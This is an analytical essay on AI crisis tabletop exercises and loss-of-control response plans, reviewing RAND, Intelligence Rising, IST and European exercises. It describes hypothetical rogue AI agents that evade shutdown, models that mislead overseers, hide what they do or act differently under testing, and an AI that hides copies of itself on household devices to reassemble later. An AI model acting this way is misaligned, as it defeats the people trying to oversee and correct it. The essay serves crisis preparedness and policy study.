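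In a game like this, the request for help could go wrong in ways the Americans had not considered. A participant playing China might demand access to American chips first. The participant playing the AI might try to turn the two governments against each other. The umpire would then use his or her knowledge of diplomacy and computer security to judge whether the networks went down in time. The Americans could learn about objections and countermoves that no script contained and try to deal with them in the next round.

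They could not easily tell how much of the outcome came from the umpire's own beliefs. An umpire who thinks that governments are slow will let the request fail, and one who expects China to fear the agents as much as America does may let it work. Military wargames sometimes give the job to separate staff, known as a white cell. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that this can help prevent doubts about the facilitator's fairness. The umpire can also explain each ruling in the debrief. In the debriefs of early Intelligence Rising games, players learned any facts that had been hidden from them and were asked to record where they disagreed with the facilitator's rulings.

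The umpire doesn't decide everything in the AI Futures exercise. A dice roll set the initial values of the AI that Adler played. The AI had to put its own survival ahead of humanity's good when the two conflicted, though it wasn't evil. AI abilities also improved at the pace forecast in AI 2027. An earlier series of tabletop exercises helped shape AI 2027, so a game that starts from its forecast is not an independent check on it. Players can still learn how they might act if AI advanced that quickly.

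Another limit is that Adler was not a superintelligence, and he assumed that his plans were probably all worse than a real one's. An umpire can compensate by letting the AI's player succeed with weak plans, but then the umpire is deciding how powerful a superintelligence would be. A win for the AI may then show little more than that the umpire expected it to win.

Fixed rules make the assumptions visible in advance. In Intelligence Rising, the request to China would become a negotiation between teams, and any resulting treaty could lead to a "defection check", in which the facilitator asks each party in secret whether it will comply or cheat. Cheating is easier if the parties put little effort into verification, so the American team could learn that it had neglected verification while trying to get China to sign.

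Dice separate the quality of a decision from its result, which a script or an umpire often fails to do. Suppose an attempt to isolate the agents works on a roll of five or six, a one-in-three chance. If two groups make the same attempt, one will succeed and the other fail in four cases out of nine, and the facilitator can show them that they made the same decision. A single run is therefore very weak evidence of whether the attempt was wise, so organisers need either many runs or a discussion of the odds.

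### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising started in 2017 as an unstructured role-play exercise at research institutes in Oxford and Cambridge. The facilitator decided the outcome of each action, sometimes with the help of a random number generator. Between 2019 and 2020 the designers turned it into a game with rules, and then into an online version.

Four teams usually play: the governments of the United States and China, and one technology company from each country. A turn covers about two years. Teams negotiate, then commit to actions without knowing what the others have chosen, and the facilitator resolves all the actions together. Besides their two policy actions, teams can assign researchers and other resources to technologies on a "technology tree", in which basic advances unlock later ones. Each team has a running count of its budget and its military, cyber and "soft" power. Teams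 may act in secret. Whether players win depends partly on their own team's goals, but in some outcomes everybody loses.

Players can invent their own policy actions, which the facilitator has to judge, so the game is not purely rule-based. For example, facilitators differed in how they resolved attempts to nationalise a company. The American government usually had to pass an additional test, such as a contest of soft power representing a court challenge, while China could take over its companies more easily.

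Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on 43 games from September 2020 to July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours of play. The games seldom ended well. In quite a few, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from completing the most advanced AI. Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop AI jointly, and cheating was common in those that did. Theft of AI models or secret methods was among the most frequent events, and it often surprised players near the end, after they had neglected security for several turns.

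Perhaps the most striking finding is that no team ever delayed releasing such a system because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered the chance to wait in almost all games. Ignorance is an unlikely explanation, because many of these players knew a good deal about AI risk and some had argued for safety earlier in the same game. However, the players faced no real danger, and the rules reward being first. The result is a reason to worry about the decisions people make at the end of a race, but it does not show that real executives would never wait. In some games players did pause earlier, before anyone had built the most advanced systems, and these games often turned out better.

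Some of the other findings follow partly from the rules. When several teams complete the most advanced AI on the last turn, each rolls separately for safety, and the story ends badly if any of the systems is unsafe. If each system had an 80% chance of being safe, the ending would be safe 80% of the time with one team, 64% with two and about 51% with three. The rules therefore make races dangerous, which may be a good model of the world, but playing more games can't confirm that it is.

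The finding that governments react too slowly also comes partly from the game's design. The designers built the game so that companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act early. In play, government teams still usually failed to act early. They tended to deal with problems that recent products had already caused, such as disinformation, while companies were working on automating most jobs.

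The games are also better evidence of what the players expected of governments than of how those governments would act. Players often portrayed China's government as at least as careful about AI safety as the American one, but 21 of the games took place in Britain and seven in the United States. The five conference games were all at events of the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in AI risk.

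### How the facilitators arrived at their findings

After each game, the organisers encouraged facilitators to fill in a form about who had played, what had happened at each stage and how prominent each of 11 themes had been. Facilitators did so for only 17 of the 43 games. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator had also written a report for the client. For the rest, the study relied largely on memory, up to four years after the game.

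Alexander Saeri, an author of the study who had not run any of the games, gave each of the three senior facilitators a summary of their own forms. The facilitators agreed on three questions: what the lessons were for policymakers, which patterns recurred, and how their own views had changed. Each facilitator first answered alone in a list of short points. Then all three met in a session led by Saeri and sorted the answers into groups on a virtual board.

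The facilitators were sensible to answer alone first, because otherwise the most confident person might have set the list for everyone. Their three sets of answers were still not independent, since they had compared experiences for years. They had also designed and run the game and helped write the study, as they acknowledge. This matters most for vague frequencies such as "most games" and "quite a few games". People remember dramatic endings better than dull ones, so an attack on the leader may seem more common than it was. A count from 43 completed forms would have been more trustworthy, and a facilitator can fill in a form in a few minutes after each game.

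The facilitators' own opinions also shifted. They became more worried that a race could lead to war and more willing to accept that China might win the race, as long as an agreement protected the independence of Western states. They may have learned something from running so many games, but years of watching a vivid model of the world that they had built themselves could also have persuaded them, even if the model was wrong.

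### From notes to findings at RAND

At every RAND session, a dedicated notetaker follows the discussion and records the key issues and the capabilities and playbooks that participants want. Smith and colleagues say that notetakers also look for needs that participants only imply. Analysts who watched the exercise then review the notes and compare runs of the same scenario.

In all four runs of the Robot Insurgency scenario, for example, participants wanted to know whether more attacks were coming, and they said this uncertainty made them favour more aggressive responses. The analysts recorded the question as a key issue and inferred from it that the government needs to be able to analyse an attack quickly and work out which other systems share the same weakness. Participants in one run also discussed such analysis as part of a larger investment in cyberdefence. Reporting how many runs raised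 each point lets readers judge how widely participants shared a view.

RAND's method is biased towards finding gaps. If notetakers look for capabilities and playbooks that participants wish they had, every session will produce a list of them, even if participants could have managed the crisis reasonably well with what they had. Notetakers could correct this by also recording which existing powers and plans participants used successfully. They could also note who raised each point and whether the facilitator prompted it.

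Implied needs are especially hard to record fairly. A participant who says "we have no idea what this thing can do" may want a government laboratory, a phone number at the company or simply a better briefing. Two people could code the same notes separately and report how often they agreed. If one codes a remark as a demand for a new laboratory and the other codes it only as confusion, the demand shouldn't appear in the report as a finding.

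The growing number of sessions has changed how RAND processes its notes. For *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (2026), a later report on 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026, Shenk, Girven and colleagues used a standard notetaking template and had an internal AI tool synthesise the results. People then reviewed the findings for accuracy and completeness. A template makes it easier to compare sessions, and an AI tool can work through 26 sets of notes much faster than an analyst. Omissions are harder for reviewers to catch than false statements, which they can check against the notes. To find a missing objection from one participant, they would have to reread the notes of that game.

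### Language models as players and umpires

An AI system that can summarise an exercise might also be able to play one. A human exercise takes a dozen busy people two hours, while a language model could play the same scenario hundreds of times overnight.

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues compared more than 100 national security experts with language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts played in teams, and the models simulated the teams' decisions in separate runs. The models and experts responded similarly overall, but the models differed on individual actions and could be more aggressive. Their behaviour also depended on the model and on whether it decided for the team directly or first simulated a discussion among the players. The simulated discussions were poor because the players agreed far too readily. Describing the players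 as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

These were early models, and later ones may well simulate an argument better. But these are the failures that matter most for a tabletop exercise. RAND learns about a crisis from disagreements between offices, so a simulated committee that always agrees would leave the notetaker with little to record. And if a player's character has no effect on the decisions, simulated runs can't show whether former cabinet secretaries would choose differently from junior analysts.

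Newer models still tend to escalate. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) reports on an experiment that placed Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini in simulated international crises. The models could reason about their opponents' thinking and showed they grasped game theory, yet the games usually involved nuclear explosions. Based on their play, Semafor calls Claude a "calculating hawk" and Gemini a "madman".

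This does not mean that the same models would recommend a nuclear strike to a real government. The crises were extreme, and the fictional regimes often faced a first strike or annihilation. The researchers also didn't use the companies' most capable versions, as Semafor points out. To find out whether the aggression came from the models or the scenarios, researchers would need people to play the same crises. RAND's rival Cold War games suggest that the game itself may matter, since human players used nuclear weapons several times in one and never in the other.

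If one AI model plays as a hawk and another as a madman, the choice of model will affect the result much as the choice of participants does. An organiser who switches to a new version halfway through a series can no longer tell whether a different decision came from a change in the scenario or from the new model. To find out, the organiser would have to repeat the earlier runs with the new version, which costs little.

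Models seem more useful for testing a scenario before an exercise than for replacing the exercise. A scenario writer could have a model play the hospital managers 50 times to see whether it finds a loophole that removes the dilemma, such as a better paper procedure. The writer can check any loophole it finds and fix the scenario, whether or not the model reasons like a hospital manager. If it finds none, the scenario still needs a trial with people, because real managers know things about their own hospitals that the model doesn't. Real managers also need the practice they get from the exercise.

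Experiments with models as players don't show whether a model could serve as an umpire. A model could rule on an invented action within seconds and give its reasons in writing. Before relying on it, organisers could describe the same action in several wordings to check that the ruling stays the same, then compare its rulings with those of several human experts. They should be particularly careful in a loss-of-control scenario, where the umpire has to judge what an AI system could do and how easily people could stop it. A model that underestimates such systems would let weak plans succeed and increase participants' confidence in them.

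## Attribution and shutdown in loss-of-control scenarios

Participants in a loss-of-control scenario have to judge what the AI system can do and whether anyone can stop it, as an umpire would, but with much less information. RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise put four groups in this position over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In the first turn, they had to respond to a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles without knowing who was behind it. In the second, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and did not communicate with anyone.

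The first two runs had more mixed groups than the third, which had junior analysts, or the fourth, which had officials. Smith and colleagues report that the first group had 12 analysts from RAND and elsewhere, one principal and one other official. The second had ten analysts and three principals. Across the four runs, 33 of the 50 participants were analysts. Despite the differences between the groups, many of the same worries came up in all of them.

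Some of the agreement comes from the script, however. In RAND's synopsis of the first turn, the government is already considering military action against suspected states and a shutdown of digital systems, so it is not surprising that all four groups discussed both. Their doubts about whether the government could carry out a shutdown are more informative, because nothing in the synopsis prompts those doubts.

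### Three suspects and three responses

Participants said that if China had launched the attack, it would be an act of war, and the United States would have to respond assertively enough to deter Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. An attack by terrorists might call for a broad international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI were responsible, the American and Chinese governments would have to work together to lock down networks before the agents spread.

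More staff or money would not remove the conflict between mobilising against China and working closely with it. To lock down networks together, the two governments would probably have to tell each other which of their systems were infected or vulnerable, and neither is likely to do that while the other is moving warships.

A wrong attribution could be worse than none. If the United States blames China for something AI agents did, the two countries may prepare for war while the agents take over more computers. If it mistakes a Chinese attack for a runaway AI, it may reveal its weak points to China and leave Taiwan exposed.

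Whether to act against the most likely suspect depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose the president's advisers think there is a 60% chance that China is responsible and a 40% chance that a rogue AI is, and that mobilising against an innocent China would be twice as bad as cooperating with a guilty one. If wrongly cooperating counts as one unit of harm, cooperation has an expected harm of 0.6 units and mobilisation has an expected harm of 0.8 (0.4 × 2). The advisers should therefore cooperate, even though they think China is probably responsible. With these weights, they would have to be more than two-thirds sure of China's guilt before mobilising. If the group is divided, a facilitator can ask separately how likely China's guilt is and how bad each mistake would be, to find out whether members disagree about the evidence or the stakes.

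Attribution also involves more than one question. Participants wanted a way to trace AI agents to their origin or owner, and they wanted to know whether an attack was deliberate or accidental. Answering one may not settle the other. Investigators might trace the agents to a Chinese company whose own engineers had lost control of them. The attack would then have come from China, but cooperating with China would still be the right response. RAND's exercise avoids this complication in its second turn by telling participants that nobody controls the agents. A version that named the owner but left the intention open would be harder, and probably closer to an early intelligence report.

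In every run, several participants suggested that the government invest in faster attribution. They also looked for no-regret actions, which are steps worth taking whatever caused the incident. They named strengthening cyberdefences for critical infrastructure and for military command and communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

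The name "no-regret" is slightly misleading, because these actions can still be serious mistakes even though they don't depend on the attacker's identity. A data centre that might be infected may also hold a hospital's records, and officials will regret disconnecting it if it turns out to be clean. Stronger defences may well take longer to build than the week between the two turns, so they are better built before an incident and are of limited help once people have started dying.

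### Dealing with China in either case

Participants feared that China or another state would take advantage of the crisis, and they asked for ways to deter this while the United States was busy with the cyberattack. In the second turn, all four groups also considered cooperation with other countries, including China, vital. They wanted officials to have set up a back channel to Beijing beforehand, so that both sides would already be familiar with the threat.

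These requests conflict somewhat, because forces on alert to deter opportunists look much like forces preparing to attack. An existing channel would help, since American officials could at least explain what the alert was for, whether or not China believed them.

Chinese officials have also been preparing for AI emergencies. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and a national standards committee issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services in September 2025, following a December 2024 draft. An American official with a warning about rogue agents might therefore find a counterpart whose job includes such incidents, but it is unclear whether that person could open Chinese networks to a joint operation.

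### Why shutdown was hard

In all four runs, participants wanted to shut down machines that the attackers might have infected, but questioned whether the United States could do so on a large scale. A shutdown can mean stopping vehicles and robots before the agents use them as weapons, disconnecting power and water systems to keep the agents out, or cutting off the data centres on which the agents are running. The first two measures might save lives, but the agents would keep running elsewhere. Cutting off data centres could stop the agents themselves, provided officials knew which data centres to choose.

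Participants didn't know which systems were most at risk. They relied on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors, but wanted more detail. Someone who knows that the energy sector is critical still doesn't know which substation to disconnect first. Smith and colleagues infer that the government needs to know which computer-controlled machines are in use in the country. A complete inventory would be hard to keep up to date and a valuable target for attackers, so a register of the most dangerous types of machine may be more realistic.

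Participants could recommend a shutdown to the president, but they also weren't sure how the government would get the companies that make, sell and operate the machines to carry it out. Some of the robots might be imports, so the government would need help from companies abroad too. The federal government's AI Action Plan also left questions of implementation and authority open, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. An exercise could test this with an inject in which a robot manufacturer refuses to act without a written order. The group would then have to name the official who signs it and the law that allows it.

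Shutdown switches built into the machines might avoid some of the delay. In two runs that included backcasting, participants worried about the switches' effects on security and civil rights, and wondered whether the government could work with so many manufacturers. Some also suggested that the switches would have to be physical parts of the machines, because the agents might already control the software. That would protect a switch from interference but could make shutdown slower, since a switch that works only by hand requires someone to go to every car. A remote command can stop a million cars within minutes, but anyone who steals the ability to send it can do the same.

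Participants expected their emergency measures to do serious social and economic harm but had no estimate of how much, so they could not judge whether a large shutdown would do less damage than the attack. Much of this information can be gathered before a crisis, unlike the attacker's identity. Water companies can find out how long they can run their pumps by hand, and banks can test how many payments they can process on a backup system. In every run, participants wanted backups that critical infrastructure could revert to if the agents had damaged the original systems beyond easy repair.

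The responses in the second turn also relied on coordination with companies, allies and civil society. Participants in one run pointed out that the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications by then. An order to shut down a power station might never arrive, or might come from the agents themselves. The other three groups may have overlooked this problem, which is easy to do in a room where everyone can talk face to face. A facilitator could raise it by giving the group two contradictory messages, both apparently from the same foreign minister, and asking which one they believe.

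### Fighting back

In the second turn, all four groups wanted to attack the agents but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Participants also wanted to know what the agents were trying to achieve and how to communicate with them. They suggested drawing up rules of engagement for an opponent that exists mainly in computer networks. Many said that an effective response might be nearly impossible if a rogue AI had really spread this far.

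In every run, at least some participants argued that defending against AI-enabled attacks would require AI-enabled defences. They wanted a playbook for continuing AI research and development during a cyberattack. This is hard to reconcile with the wish to isolate data centres, because defenders need data centres too. A group that plans to do both should decide in advance which data centres to keep running and how to check that they have not been compromised.

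### What to ask of civilians

Two of the four groups discussed the public. In the first turn they mainly wanted to prevent a panic that would interfere with their response, and in the second they also considered how people might protect themselves. Some participants thought that a threat of this size might call for a kind of civil defence, in which civilians could even destroy machines that posed a risk. Others replied that vigilantes might wreck systems the country needed to end the crisis. The groups didn't settle the question, but they agreed that any strategy would need effective public messaging.

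This dispute is partly the problem of targeted shutdown again, with less information. If the National Security Council can't tell which robots are infected, members of the public who attack robots with hammers certainly can't, and they might destroy one that is delivering insulin. Asking people to switch off their own machines would be a more modest request, and they could switch them back on if the warning proved false. But some people depend on such machines for heating or medical care, so the government would still need a list of exceptions before it made the announcement.

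### Simulations that begin elsewhere

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, ran a simulation on 8 April 2025 during a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington. IST's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes the scenario, in which ambiguous intelligence suggests that a leading AI laboratory may have lost control of a system. Signs of foreign interference and weaknesses in infrastructure then appear, and China may have achieved AGI. Participants played American bodies, such as the Central Intelligence Agency and the State Department, and foreign actors, including China.

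As in RAND's exercise, the teams struggled to work out what had happened and how forcefully to respond. One attendee, Peter Huang, said that "there is nothing in place—no plan, no manual" for such events, and added that writing a plan to cover every possible threat seemed impossible. RAND's participants wanted a detailed response plan, but if Huang is right, officials might get more use from short procedures for tasks common to many crises, such as verifying a report from a laboratory or isolating a data centre.

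The IST scenario also starts earlier. If a system is still inside the laboratory, the most urgent call is to the people who run its computers, and officials may be able to stop it without interfering with any power station. The organisers' account lists the questions that teams faced but doesn't report what they decided, so it supports RAND's findings about uncertainty better than it supports any particular remedy.

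*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) also reports that two IST exercises confirmed a "very real knowledge and perception gap" about the consequences of loss of control. The paper's working group had suspected that policymakers lacked a general awareness of the subject. That may be true, but crisis simulations are designed to confuse people, and a participant who hesitates may understand loss of control and still not know what to do about it. A short questionnaire before the opening briefing would separate a lack of understanding from uncertainty about how to respond.

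The IST researchers also doubt that a real loss of control would look much like RAND's story. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Tkeshelashvili says that loss of control happens incrementally, as a model first withholds information, then misleads people, then acts against their intentions, while appearing normal most of the time. She thinks the most dangerous case is one so gradual that nobody notices until it is too late. Their report proposes warning levels from zero to five. At level 3, several incidents in real products show a consistent pattern. At level 4, incidents are widespread and do measurable harm, and there is evidence that systems are concealing what they do. At level 5, attempts to correct the systems no longer work. Verma explains that the step from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation.

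On this scale, the Robot Insurgency scenario begins at about level 4 and is close to level 5 a week later. Its participants never face the earlier choice of whether to restrict a popular product because of a worrying pattern in its records, when nobody has died and the developer objects. That choice could be harder, and would do more good. The evidence for a gradual loss of control is limited, though. Deceptive behaviour in tests and occasional incidents in products show what an early stage might look like, but not how quickly the later stages would follow. Exercises should probably include both a slow case and a sudden one.

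*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) sorts loss-of-control scenarios into eight kinds, based on whether access to the AI capability is concentrated or diffuse, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI systems have already begun to improve themselves. Robot Insurgency covers one or perhaps two of these kinds, since its agents are spread around the world, the harm is tangible, and self-improvement has no stated role. Findings about targeted shutdown might not apply where the harm is intangible, such as a slow loss of human influence over a company's decisions, because there would be no obvious machine to switch off.

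RAND's 2026 synthesis covers a wider range of crises, drawing on 26 games from June 2025 to February 2026. Each game used one of five scenarios: Remote Control, European Energy, Cyber Surprise, Business and Civil Society, or Geopolitics of Energy on the Korean Peninsula. Shenk, Girven and colleagues also counted 26 games in their report on two scenarios, but the sets of games overlap, so the totals can't be added.

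The earlier exercise, Robot Insurgency, is not one of the five, so the synthesis can't directly confirm its findings. The synthesis examines what players would need if social legitimacy, economic stability and technical control might all collapse. This problem is broader than the one in Robot Insurgency, where economic damage came up mainly as a side effect of emergency measures and half the groups didn't discuss how the public would react. Officials who stopped the agents by cutting off people's wages and electricity might regain technical control but find that nobody followed their next instruction. Judging by their titles, the energy scenarios also take the crisis outside the United States, where an American president can't order a shutdown.

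### What two proposed plans would fix

Three months before the Robot Insurgency report, RAND published its main proposal for such emergencies, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025). The paper found that governments and developers had no common framework for recognising a loss of control and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. Detection relies largely on developers' own tests and monitoring, and a model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are even harder to monitor.

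Several of Somani and colleagues' recommendations would have helped RAND's fictional committee. If governments had tracked large computing resources, officials would have had a better idea of which data centres to isolate. With confidential disclosure channels and protection for whistleblowers, a developer's staff might have given a warning before the attack. Somani and colleagues also want developers to write escalation protocols and practise them regularly, so that an engineer who notices something alarming knows whom to tell. These measures would help officials find the agents, but would do less to stop an infected vehicle or restart a water system.

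The missing threshold matters most in slower crises, since 26 deaths and a worldwide cyberattack are clearly an emergency even without a formal definition. Stix and colleagues offer one possible threshold, classing an event as only a "deviation" if it causes less economic damage than the US government uses to identify national-level events in its Strategic National Risk Assessment. Officials already know this standard, but it measures damage, which may come late. IST's warning levels could trigger action sooner, although people would have to agree on what counts as a consistent pattern.

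*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) examines in more detail how a shutdown might work. Gruetzemacher, who also led the study of Intelligence Rising, distinguishes "adversarial" incidents, in which an AI system intentionally undermines human control, from "accidental" ones, in which humans lose control because systems interact too quickly or people have come to depend on them. For adversarial incidents, he recommends increasingly severe measures that authorities keep in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. For accidental ones, he recommends circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs that are easy to reset, like the rules that halt share trading during a crash. Each set of measures has three classes, and the ideas from RAND's exercise fall into all of them.

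| Class | If an AI system is resisting | If the cause is accidental | Comparable idea in Robot Insurgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no serious restriction of infrastructure | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI tools used as countermeasures | Automatic kill switches, human checkpoints | Isolating one infected data centre |
| 1: serious restrictions | Splitting or shutting down networks, denying computing power | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, national network splits | Locking down networks with China, disabling risky robots |
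| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic side effects | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Electromagnetic pulse weapons |

The classes would give a divided committee a common language. Participants who say "shut it down" would have to specify whether they mean a single building or a national power grid.

The committee would still need to know what kind of incident it faced. Gruetzemacher's distinction is about the AI system's behaviour, while RAND's participants mainly wanted to know about human intentions. If agents escaped through an engineer's carelessness and then resisted shutdown, the incident would be an accident in the ordinary sense but adversarial in Gruetzemacher's. Nobody in RAND's second turn knows the agents' motives, so the committee could not be sure whether to use a circuit breaker or the ladder. Gruetzemacher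 acknowledges that recognising the difference will be very important, but he leaves detection and verification out of his framework, so for now his plan replaces the problem of identifying human intentions with the problem of classifying the AI system's behaviour.

Circuit breakers could reduce the attribution problem because they respond to abnormal behaviour regardless of its cause. If thousands of vehicles behave strangely at once, an automatic cut-off can disconnect them whether a state, a terrorist or a faulty update is responsible. Gruetzemacher expects such devices to meet relatively little political opposition, comparing them to emergency shutdown systems in nuclear plants. The civil-rights worries in RAND's exercise give some reason to doubt this. Car owners may object to a cut-off that a government can trigger, even though nuclear plant operators accept one for their own reactors.

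Gruetzemacher also wants a circuit breaker to disconnect the system by default if somebody tampers with it. This is sensible for a data centre that trains AI models, but less obviously safe for a hospital or a water plant, where an attacker could cause a shutdown by damaging the breaker.

Gruetzemacher proposes that authorities adopt a class of measures once the damage from the incident is about as large as the damage the measures themselves would do. This gives the economists in the room something to estimate, but taken literally, the rule delays action too long when harm is growing fast. Suppose an incident has done $1 billion of damage, the total doubles every day, and a shutdown would cost $64 billion. The rule would trigger the shutdown after six days, for a total cost of $128 billion, while an immediate shutdown would have kept the total to $65 billion. It would be better to compare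 the cost of a shutdown with the further damage it would prevent, and Gruetzemacher comes closer to this when he requires that the threat exceed the cost of a class 2 shutdown. Officials would then have to forecast the incident's growth, which in the first days could be little more than a guess.

To make countries more resilient, he proposes that they secure supplies of food, medicine and power beforehand, so that a shutdown does less harm and leaders can order one with more confidence. He also suggests that robots should stop working unless they regularly receive an encrypted permission from a system under human control, with the check built into their hardware. Such a rule would have given RAND's participants a way to stop robots without visiting each one. It would apply only to robots with the necessary hardware, so the benefit would come slowly.

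The framework adds the decision of when to turn everything back on, which RAND's script ends too early to test. Containing the agents doesn't remove them, and if officials reconnect the networks too soon, the crisis may start again. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI system that has hidden pieces of itself on thousands of household devices, and a program that monitors the news and reassembles the system once restrictions ease. This is speculative, but simpler remnants could cause the same problem. In a third turn, the committee could decide whether to reconnect a country that has been offline for ten days, with food running short and an expert who is 90% sure that the agents are gone.

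Neither plan fully settles who gives the orders. Somani and colleagues recommend protocols and better coordination across sectors and borders. Gruetzemacher says that each escalation should need approval from a higher level, and he acknowledges that his framework still needs a discussion of international coordination. To use either plan, a government would have to specify which offices give the orders, what legal powers they have and who their deputies are. A tabletop exercise could then test these arrangements by making the first person in line unavailable.

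In a footnote, Gruetzemacher suggests that the people who control critical infrastructure may need a protocol for shutting it down without further instructions if officials can't reach them. This would address the problem that one of RAND's groups noticed, but it would be considerably risky. A storm or a telephone network fault can also cut a power station off from its government, so staff would need to know what other signs of an AI emergency to look for before switching off the electricity.

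## Thresholds, dependence on developers and escalation in misuse scenarios

Officials in the Robot Insurgency scenario have no one to ask about the AI agents, because nobody controls them. When criminals misuse a company's model, officials can contact the company, but this helped less than one might expect in the three exercises described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). RAND Europe developed the exercises with Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The participants were senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France.

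Each session had 15 to 20 participants, who played cabinet ministers over two turns. The crisis concerned FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model whose developer the ministers' government had publicly backed and funded. Criminals were using FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competing open-weight model appeared with equivalent capabilities and few safety constraints.

The scenario doesn't depend on AGI. RAND has also reported on 17 games that it ran in Europe or with European scenarios between October 2025 and February 2026, but in those, advances in AGI outpace governance. An official can dismiss AGI as a distant prospect more easily than they can dismiss a program that helps criminals break into computers.

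### Deciding whether it was a crisis

Participants in the FlowGPT exercises debated how fast and widespread AI-enabled cyberattacks must become before they are a national crisis rather than a routine operational problem. This took time they could have spent responding. Criminal attacks are likely to come one at a time, hitting a hospital one day and a haulage company the next, and each may look routine.

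Shamir and colleagues report that participants wanted escalation thresholds agreed in advance. The exact threshold may matter less than officials expect when attacks increase quickly. Suppose a country normally has 20 serious attacks a week, and criminals using an AI model raise the number by half every week. The weekly count passes 60 after three weeks and 100 after four. Setting the threshold at 100 instead of 60 would therefore delay escalation by only about a week, and officials could easily spend that long debating the choice. If attacks increase slowly, the choice makes a bigger difference, but officials also have more time to discuss it.

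A government can set different thresholds for different actions. Calling a meeting or asking the developer for its records disrupts little, so a low threshold makes sense even if it causes several false alarms a year. Taking a popular model offline is far more disruptive and should require stronger evidence. If each threshold triggers a particular action, ministers can discuss whether that action is worth taking, which is easier than discussing whether the incident is a "crisis".

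Choosing what to count is harder. The Paris Peace Forum (2026), which brings governments and companies together on international problems, argues in a white paper that the most consequential gap in governance is a lack of evidence on actual misuse. Over the past three years, more effort has gone into assessing what models can do than into reporting across borders how attackers use them and with what effect. The Forum thinks policymakers can now assume, for most purposes, that attackers use AI, and should ask how much it adds to their capabilities.

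Once nearly every attacker uses AI, a threshold that counts "AI-enabled" attacks measures cybercrime in general. A threshold based on damage avoids this problem, because officials can count closed hospitals without knowing which software the attackers used. But before restricting FlowGPT, they would still need evidence that it had contributed to the damage.

### Relying on the developer's account

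The fictional government had no reliable way to assess FlowGPT's risks itself. It relied on the developer's voluntary assessments, which might be biased, and the developer also chose what other information to share. A company in this position has a reason to describe the misuse as rare and nearly solved.

Even a fully honest developer would know only part of what happened. It may be able to see which accounts asked for help with malicious code, but not whether the code worked or whom it hurt. Victims and police see the damage, but often don't know which model the attackers used. The Paris Peace Forum calls this "fragmented visibility". Officials could learn more by combining the two sets of records, for example by checking whether suspicious accounts were active just before each attack.

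Participants wanted governments to have independent technical capacity to evaluate AI risks and structured information flows with developers. An evaluator can test whether FlowGPT can break into a hospital's network, but the government needs the developer's records to find out how many criminals tried it last month. Shamir and colleagues point out that public funding and procurement would give governments leverage to obtain more information. A grant agreement could, for instance, give named officials access to records of misuse within 24 hours of a request. Developers that take no public money would need a different incentive, such as a legal duty to report incidents.

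Several other RAND publications make similar recommendations. In *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025) recommend expanding government AI expertise and access. Shenk, Girven and colleagues, reporting on their 26 games about economic and social disruption, urge governments to evaluate frontier systems themselves instead of relying on laboratories' reports. They also recommend playbooks for managing relations with dominant AI firms, from information-sharing to emergency intervention.

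This agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because it comes from one organisation that often uses the same exercise format. The UK AI Security Institute also has an interest, because it does independent evaluation itself. The recommendation is probably still right, because a government that can't check a company's claims has little basis for deciding how far to trust them.

There is some sign of the same weakness outside the exercises. *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion*, an opinion piece from the Washington think tank CEPA, argues that Europe has legal authority but no body able to evaluate sensitive frontier models under conditions that companies and security agencies would accept. Mythos is an advanced model made by the AI company Anthropic. Britain, by contrast, has secure testing processes and a close relationship with the United States. If CEPA is right, a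 European government might be entitled to demand access to a model but have nowhere suitable to test it. A testing facility takes much longer to build than the crisis in an exercise lasts, so ministers who discover they need one during a real crisis will have to manage without it.

### Acting against a national champion

FlowGPT's developer is a "national champion", a company that a government supports to make the country strong in an important industry. Acting against this strategic asset required ministers to admit a failure of governance and accept political and economic damage.

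A cabinet should weigh the loss of jobs or a useful product against the damage from the attacks, but it should treat embarrassment differently, because that is mainly a loss to the ministers themselves. Embarrassment doesn't make the criminals any less dangerous, but the prospect of it gives ministers a reason to believe the developer's reassurances. An evaluator that answers to the ministry that funded FlowGPT would have the same reason, so the evaluator needs to be independent of both that ministry and the developer.

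A facilitator could bring this out by asking what the group would do if a foreign company had made FlowGPT. If ministers would block the foreign model within the hour, they should be able to explain why they are more patient with the domestic one. A good explanation may be that a government usually has more legal power over a company on its own territory, so it may be able to get the safeguards improved without a ban. But if nobody can think of a good explanation, the group is probably protecting its reputation.

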